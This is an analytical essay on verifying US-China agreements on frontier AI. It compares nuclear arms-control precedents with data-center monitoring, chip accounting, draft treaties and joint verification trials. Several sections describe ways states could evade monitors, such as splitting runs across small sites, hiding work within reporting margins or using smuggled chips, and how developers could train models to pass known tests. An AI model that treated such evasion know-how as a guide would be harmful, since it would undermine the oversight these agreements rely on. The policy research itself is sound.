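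Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves and guarded them closely. Private companies now lead AI development, and the US military depends on them for new technology, according to McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A government that agreed to inspections would have to impose them on companies whose models and methods are worth billions, and those companies can lobby against the inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the US pharmaceutical industry opposed verification of the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

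Inspectors already have experience with private companies. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Baker notes that many of the energy companies under safeguards are private. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only very large-scale AI development. That estimate dates from 2023, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

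Companies also reveal a lot by announcing projects, applying for permits and losing staff to competitors. A state would probably run a covert project itself or supervise it closely, so commercial secrecy is mainly an obstacle at declared sites.

### The cost of one missed violation

Missing one nuclear test usually does limited harm, because states have needed several to develop a new weapon. North Korea carried out six. If monitors had a 20% chance of detecting each of six tests, they would have a 74% chance of detecting at least one. A single AI training run with the same 20% chance of detection would have an 80% chance of going undetected.

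In practice, a covert project would need more than one training run. Developers test ideas in smaller runs first, and the state would have to train new models to keep up as others improved theirs. But one successful model could be enough if it gave the state a lasting lead.

Nuclear weapons are also much harder to copy. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a copied AI model. Hatz notes that the danger of releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Detecting a violation after a training run can justify penalties but cannot recover copies of the model. Daley therefore wants continuous checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties that could include extra inspections or a loss of market access.

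### The advantage of a concentrated chip supply

Seismologists could establish that a state had tested a bomb, but not that it lacked the means to test one. An accurate count of a state's chips could provide some assurance about its means, because it would limit the size of any secret training run. The closest nuclear counterpart is accounting for uranium and plutonium, and chips should be easier to track. Baker describes the supply chain for advanced chips as highly concentrated, while uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out.

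*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares compute with the other things AI needs: data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. Only compute is both fairly specialized and physically large, so inspectors can track it without looking into much unrelated activity. This advantage will probably shrink as China makes more of its own chips.

### How the problems feed each other

Each of these difficulties might be manageable alone, but Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that verification problems in AI make one another worse. Daley imagines a US-China agreement, much like the running example, in which both states declare any training run above a compute threshold and accept monitoring of it. Daley assumes that both want warning of the other's progress. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to give such warning.

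The cycle has four steps:

1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Suppose a country has ten declared sites with 100,000 H100s each and offers weekly totals of chip use that are accurate to within 5%. That margin could hide the work of up to 50,000 chips, enough to finish the running example in 58 days. Critics abroad demand hourly figures for every building. These would reduce the uncertainty, but they would also reveal when the country's leading developer starts large experiments and how often its equipment fails, so the country refuses.

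Both halves of the cycle have Cold War precedents, in the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe and in the 1963 deadlock over the number of inspections. Daley adds that each problem intensifies the other, and that AI speeds up the process. Better analysis lets the monitoring state learn more from the same data, including things it was not supposed to learn, so a technical advance in monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

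This is plausible, but Daley does not show how strong the effect would be, and the history of nuclear inspections partly contradicts it. According to Baker, IAEA inspections at first covered only research and other experimental reactors. They later expanded to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities and, from the 1990s, to the search for undeclared ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Limited access gave governments experience that made them willing to grant more. The last IAEA expansion also required a shock, the discovery that Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret.

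An agreement could also make doubt about one building less likely to lead to demands for permanent access to all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive inspections or a temporary shutdown would follow only if those failed.

For this part of the cycle, Daley proposes testing claims about evasion before they become fixed negotiating positions. The testers would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who paid for the work and have others repeat it. A jointly trusted panel could handle tests too sensitive to publish. Something similar might have shortened the argument over decoupling, in which each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise warns against planning for the worst case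 and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The work would have to move quickly, because experts working on AI will not have the two decades that the Group of Scientific Experts had to prepare for the test ban.

### Filterability

To reduce the fear of spying, Daley proposes that monitoring be "filterable". The system's design should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else inspectors might learn, since a promise by inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

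Seismic monitoring needed little filtering to protect secrets, because the waves reveal a test's location and approximate yield but very little about the device. Missile inspections needed more filtering. As Baker describes, under the New START treaty the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the objects inside, so inspectors could count the warheads without learning their technical details.

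For AI, the sealed room in Cankaya's design would work in a similar way, because only a verdict leaves it. A "pass" or "fail" is a single bit, while a model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model this way. Patterns over time are harder to conceal. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if an intelligence agency combines them with satellite images and records of hiring and chip purchases. The agency could also store the reports and analyze them again years later with better AI.

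Designers would have to test how much information leaks over many reports, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. Human inspectors remember what they see, but if a program does the inspecting, both sides can check beforehand that it keeps only the information it needs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this method by running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. The method also protects the inspecting side's tests. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions can train the model to pass.

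Harack concedes that confidential computing, the commercial technology behind such checks, was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China. Filtering therefore looks achievable sooner for commercial models than for military programs. Daley acknowledges that filtering also cannot limit what a rival learns from its own spies and satellites.

### AI as a tool for monitors and evaders

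According to *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), machine learning could help analysts notice changes in satellite images of sensitive sites and combine weak clues such as unusual purchases. Inspectors could also use a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of a facility, to prepare better questions before they arrive. These examples come from nuclear, chemical and biological monitoring, but a search for hidden data centers would involve much the same work.

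Evaders would have AI too, and it could worsen three problems that Daley distinguishes. The first is detecting a hidden cluster. The second is working out who did how much of a run split among several companies or countries. The third is that more efficient algorithms can let a state reach, without breaking the rule, a capability that the threshold was meant to prevent. This last problem is the most troubling, since even perfect monitoring would find no violation.

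Better processing of seismic records mainly helped states detect nuclear tests. It did little for a state trying to hide one, which still had to excavate an enormous cavity. In AI, the same advances can help both the state that is monitoring and the state that is hiding something. They can also benefit one state more than its rival, because the state with better models can search more effectively and infer more from what the other discloses. The state with weaker models then has a reason to refuse monitoring, even on formally equal terms.

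AI will probably help monitors most where they have more evidence than they can examine, such as satellite images of thousands of industrial sites. It will help much less with a small site in an existing factory, where there may be almost nothing to see.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. Arms control often works by counting weapons and capping their number, as the START treaties did with missiles. Dodge and Hochberg call applying this logic to AI a "category error", since they see AI as a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industrial base. One model could help a lawyer, a phishing scammer and a protein designer on a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, trained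 models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspections and ceilings suit none of these. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.

They also expect China to cheat on the treaty, while the rule of law would hold American companies to it. As evidence of how badly existing controls fail, they cite a 2025 fraud case in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access for as long as it can. They cite estimates that today's bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years.

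The objection is right about rules on how people use AI, because no one can tell from an inventory whether a model wrote a legal brief or a phishing email. Shaw and colleagues, who favor restraint, also think AI is a poor fit for treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor.

This objection is much weaker against a rule about training. The 10^26 FLOP rule applies whatever the model is for, and computing time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they run, which inspectors with enough access could measure. Test bans prohibited an activity rather than capping the number of weapons, so verifying them did not require counting warheads. Nuclear safeguards are another precedent, since inspectors account for dangerous material within a large civilian industry.

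Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has the same weakness they find in treaties. They want export controls to cover cloud services and chips "already in the wild", which would require finding out who has the chips and who uses them. One could reply that export controls make chips scarcer for a rival even if some are smuggled through, while a treaty that one state evades can leave the state that complies worse off. That is a good reason to insist on strong verification before accepting strict limits, but a weak reason to refuse a duty to declare large training runs.

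The worry about cheating is stronger than the claim of a category error. American companies face courts and a free press, so an unverified promise would probably bind the United States more than China. However, that is a reason to include inspections in any agreement. The main historical example cited is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the other powers knew about those violations and did not respond, so better detection would have changed little.

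### The case that data centers are verifiable

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes conditions that make verification hard: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve rapidly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. The paper still concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centers after about five years of serious effort, although not today. For AI-enabled weapons, the same effort would raise the prospects for verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

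The report's main scheme combines monitoring hardware in data centers with a separate, jointly checked facility for examining records. Its pessimistic assumptions make the conclusion more credible, but they also greatly increase the work required. If training can take place at many small sites, inspections have to cover those too, which exposes more secrets. The five years also begin only when governments make the effort. A "yes" in the report's table doesn't indicate how likely detection would be, and a state facing a decisive loss would care a great deal whether the probability was 60% or 95%.

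Baker reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the expected challenges with nuclear precedents one at a time. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so states should be able to disclose the locations of data centers. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main challenges would be no worse than ones states have already managed. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though undetected violations would not appear in that record. The comparison also does not fully answer Daley, because a state might accept each burden separately but refuse them all together.

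*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. But inspections need the kind of access that states are most reluctant to grant, so they would work best for simple questions, such as whether a data center is switched off.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where a method does not transfer to AI, because past failures can serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. China could raise the same objection to a limit that froze an American lead in AI, however well inspectors could verify compliance.

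## Which agreements present means of detection could support

An agreement that is more expensive for states can be easier to verify. Switching off all AI data centers would be very expensive, but inspectors could check it more easily than a rule that allowed operators to train small models in them. The table ranks seven possible agreements by how much monitors would have to detect.

| Agreement | What monitors must detect | Main methods | Readiness in December 2026 |
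|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large data centers | Large clusters that nobody reported | Satellites, intelligence, public records | Usable now |
| Declaration of large training runs | Unreported runs at declared sites, and hidden clusters | Logs, power sensors, chip accounts | Notices could start now, but the checks are prototypes |
| Halt with data centers switched off | Any AI chips still running | Inspectors, seals, meters, thermal images | Usable now at declared sites |
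| Inference only | Any training, or any unapproved model | Recomputation, network taps, slower links | Designs and early tests |
| Cap on training compute | The total size of every run, across all sites | The same methods, with very accurate chip accounts | Several years away |
| Limits on research | Forbidden experiments and ideas | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | Could start soon, with unknown reliability |
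| Rules on AI in mobile weapons | The software in each device and how soldiers use it | Device inspections, sealed logs | Mostly speculative |

The three findings of Harack and colleagues broadly fit this order. They find that rules on data centers could become verifiable within a few years, that detailed rules on AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify, and that research and policy work done now would make later verification cheaper and less risky for the states that accept it.

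Harack and colleagues also consider agreements that restrict nobody. States could already verify a joint AI project, because a shared institution normally shows its members how it uses their resources. They could also share chips or knowledge about risks, if the giver could tolerate some misuse. A joint system for detecting AI emergencies is harder to verify, because it would need deep access to the computations. Harack and colleagues rate it as unverifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years.

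### Notices and declarations

How well monitors could check a duty to report large data centers depends on what counts as large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in 2025, gives rough estimates. Sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, and intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. At 1.4 kW per chip, these sizes correspond to 140, 14, 1.4 and 0.14 MW.

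A reporting threshold of 10,000 chips would be useful because a single unreported site just below it would need more than nine months for a 10^26 FLOP run. But it may be optimistic to expect searches to find sites of around that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which shares an author with the draft treaty, predicted that searches would work better above 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 chips could finish the same run in two months.

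The reports would not have to be public. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement attached to START I.

Governments could also start declaring large training runs before they had good ways to check the declarations. The draft treaty includes a hypothetical five-stage path from today's politics to a full agreement. The United States and China notify each other of major runs in the second stage, and test ways of verifying chip use only in the third. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would go further by requiring audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance for any run above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, which would reveal much more about declared runs but nothing about undeclared ones.

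The main doubt about declarations is how many chips the first inventory would miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and could complete the 10^26 FLOP training run in four and a half days. A duty to declare training runs could work despite that uncertainty, but an agreement to limit training could not, because anyone with undeclared chips could keep training while everyone else was held back.

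### A halt with the data centers switched off

Under a halt, inspectors at a declared site only have to confirm that the chips are idle, not work out what they are computing. An idle building uses little electricity and gives off little heat, and inspectors can put seals on its power supply.

The draft treaty requires an operator to turn off a site's chips if monitors cannot establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Weak workload checks would then reduce the operator's computing time rather than the other side's confidence. This is one of the draft's best ideas, because it gives operators a reason to help develop better checks.

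Its schedule is less convincing. States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The running example takes only 100 days, so a state could finish it before the registration deadline. The paper mentions a faster alternative, in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days, but raises the concern that a staged schedule would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

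A halt is also easy to reverse. A 1,000 MW site could complete the 10^26 run four days after its owner switched it back on. If states dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, the authors think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors decided against dismantling so that people could keep using existing models. They mention the option of installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, though few governments would welcome one in their own data centers.

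### Inference only, and caps on training

If data centers are to reopen for customers but not for training, monitors have to know which models are running. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a very simple declaration would help, one that gives a digital fingerprint of the approved model and the identities of the chips that will run it. They think engineers could design, build and install verification devices outside the chips in perhaps several months. New mechanisms inside the chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

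Controlling what the approved models are used for is harder. The 2025 draft treaty said that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. Models have become far more capable since then, so a rule that allows only inference now covers less of what its supporters fear. The draft had already warned that monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement.

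Because a cap on training compute would let developers keep training, it would be less restrictive than an inference-only rule but harder to verify. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the running example. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and give written approval after examining the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap is strict, since 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The draft therefore also limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP.

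The authors calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a state could leave unregistered, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 100 H100s would take less than four months, and the authors expect searches to become quite difficult at about that size. The draft's cap is therefore too low for monitors to enforce reliably by finding buildings alone, so the draft also depends on chip accounts and informants.

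Harack and colleagues distinguish blunt limits on training from fine-grained ones. A blunt limit restricts how operators may connect their chips, for example by allowing only small fixed groups. Inspectors can check the wiring without learning anything about the work the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues cite an analysis in which such arrangements made violations about a hundred times as costly. But a blunt limit slows permitted work too, and a determined state could still pay the extra cost.

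Under a fine-grained limit, the developer submits a training plan with the data, the algorithm and the settings. After training, it must use a complete record of the run to prove that the plan produced the model. Such a limit could support a real ban on large runs without slowing other work. Checking compliance requires access to almost everything a developer wants to keep secret, so Harack and colleagues expect the checks to take place on computers that neither side controls alone.

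### Limits on research

The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because better algorithms weaken any fixed compute cap. It would ban some work on training across scattered sites because such training would make hidden clusters more useful.

Monitors would then have to find out what people are working on. The paper estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum. The draft also limits larger training runs to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

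These measures could start sooner than most technical checks, but nobody knows how well they would work. A few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice if they were pursuing a different approach to AI. Counting researchers will also become less informative as AI models do more of the research.

How much this matters depends on how often small teams make large discoveries. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A participant in the online discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare. That is reassuring for an agreement that lasts a few years, but MIRI's agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary.

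### AI in mobile weapons

A state could try to show in several ways that its drones obeyed a rule on AI. It could let inspectors confirm that the AI has no connection to the trigger, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. It could show that the drones contain an approved model. Or it could keep sealed records to prove later that its soldiers had used the drones as the rule required.

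Harack and colleagues examine all of these and find serious problems with each. Hardware inspections are technically possible, but almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Approving a model gives little lasting assurance, because the owner can install different software once the inspectors have left. Sealed records don't require speculative technology, but human judges would probably have to read them to decide whether an attack was lawful, and would learn military secrets in the process.

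The authors are more hopeful about military data centers. An armed force could commit to its records immediately and let others check them after an agreed delay, perhaps without revealing where the computers are.

The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions belongs with the rules on weapons. It may not need much verification if commanders on both sides want human control for their own reasons.

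### How much trust and access the plans assume

All of the detailed plans assume that the United States and China will distrust each other, but they differ in what each country would have to reveal.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a US-China deal called *Plan A* that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, the plan would track 98.5% of AI chips with the help of audited "whitesites". It allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that untrackable compute will not become feasible for about ten years.

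| Plan | Access it requires | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Joint inspection of hardware, with automated checks on secret data | About five years of serious effort |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Foreign inspectors in data centers, who can examine code and data | 120 days to register chips, with unverifiable ones switched off |
| AI Futures Project | Audited chip sites and public AI research | One to two years |

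The estimates of preparation time conflict less than they seem to. One to two years seems plausible for developing devices that sit outside the chips, but optimistic for installing them everywhere and persuading two intelligence services that they work. Harack and colleagues allow more time partly because they want checks that could cover military computing.

The coverage figure also calls for caution, because if 98.5% applied to the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario, 3 million would remain untracked. That is enough to finish the 10^26 run in about a day, though many of those chips would presumably be scattered among small owners instead of serving one secret project. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules against critics who fear a "global panopticon", and explains that they are meant to make the deal "trustless",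 so that neither side can defect even if it wants to. That claim is too strong, because the scenario itself includes a covert project.

The draft treaty has a different weakness, which is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The two countries initially make up the Executive Council, which has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The other country would learn something from a veto, but not what was inside the building. If the council does approve an inspection, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, far less than the 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

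Harack and colleagues propose putting their jointly checked facility for examining records in a neutral data center, perhaps in a third country. Nothing would go in or out without the consent of both rivals. The rivals could start building the facility immediately, but Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of its security problems. They call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. If it worked, states could also move some of their own AI chips there, so that leaving the agreement would mean losing those chips.

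*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, is less prescriptive. Written by Chinese, American and other authors, it discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and describes three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight includes inspections and audits, proof includes cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure includes controls on chips and networks.

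Oversight could start soonest but exposes the most information, while proof promises to expose the least. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that only signed statements from chips were fast enough for large-scale use, and those statements require both sides to trust the chips. Infrastructure controls fall between oversight and proof, since inspectors need access to install them but less access afterwards. The mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge.

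### Would a partial agreement help?

In 1963 the nuclear powers banned the tests they could detect most easily and continued testing underground. An AI agreement could similarly cover only large data centers, and the MIRI paper cites the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with what monitors can detect. The usefulness of such an agreement would depend on whether it required disclosure or prohibited something.

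A prohibition would lead developers to hide their work. If states banned large training runs only at sites above 10,000 chips, a developer could divide the 29,000 chips in the running example among three smaller sites. The ban would also encourage research into distributed training and make every later search harder. Work at small, secret sites might also be less safe, because fewer outsiders could examine it.

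A duty to report large sites would cause much less displacement to smaller ones, since a company would gain little by splitting up a data center just to avoid reporting it. A state with a secret military program would still have a reason to stay below the reporting threshold, but it would probably have hidden the program anyway.

Moving nuclear tests underground at least reduced fallout, but moving a training run into smaller buildings has no comparable benefit because the finished model is equally dangerous wherever its developer trained it. A partial ban on training would therefore be useful only if evading it were slow or expensive. Limits on how operators connect their chips might achieve that for a while.

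A partial agreement is also the most likely kind. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the US-China talks to take at least one to two years and to produce a layered arrangement instead of a single treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If each country mainly improves safety at home, neither has to prove much to the other. The two countries could add reports on large data centers to such an arrangement without making the rest of it depend on verification.

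### Joint trials before negotiations

Several groups want the two countries to test verification methods before they negotiate limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a suitable subject for joint research. Shih and colleagues discuss how to make such research trustworthy to both sides. Under the draft treaty's staged path, each government does early research before the two test their protocols together.

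Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes several layers of verification and a red team that tries to defeat them and publishes its negative results. Its model is Project Vela, the American research program on detecting nuclear tests. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in such a program, but publishing failures would make the results more credible. Because Vela was a national program, the Group of Scientific Experts, in which scientists from rival states tested a shared system, is a closer model for trials whose results both the United States and China would have to believe.

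Nobody has settled who would run the trials. Scientists and engineers could begin without governments, using commercial chips and models that contain no state secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend open projects, rewards for finding flaws, and official permission for academics from different countries to work together. Governments would have to join before any trial in a sensitive data center. A third country could host equipment that neither rival wanted the other to control.

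A first trial could use one commercial data center in each country. A red team would hide training runs among ordinary customer work, and monitors from both countries would try to find them without learning the operator's secrets. The trial might take about a year, if engineers needed six months to build the devices and the red team needed another six to attack them.

Even a small trial could produce useful numbers. If monitors found all of 29 hidden runs, the two sides could be 95% confident of a detection rate above 90% for runs of that kind, because 0.9^29 is less than 5%. Showing a detection rate above 95% with the same confidence would take 59 runs without a miss. The trial would also have to measure false alarms. If there were none in 30 days, the two sides could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one every ten days.

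None of this would test how well governments can find undeclared sites. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that further work could considerably improve the AI Futures Project's estimates of covert projects. Each government could do some of that work alone by having one agency hide a small data center at home and another try to find it. It could keep the results secret, but its rival would then have no reason to believe them.
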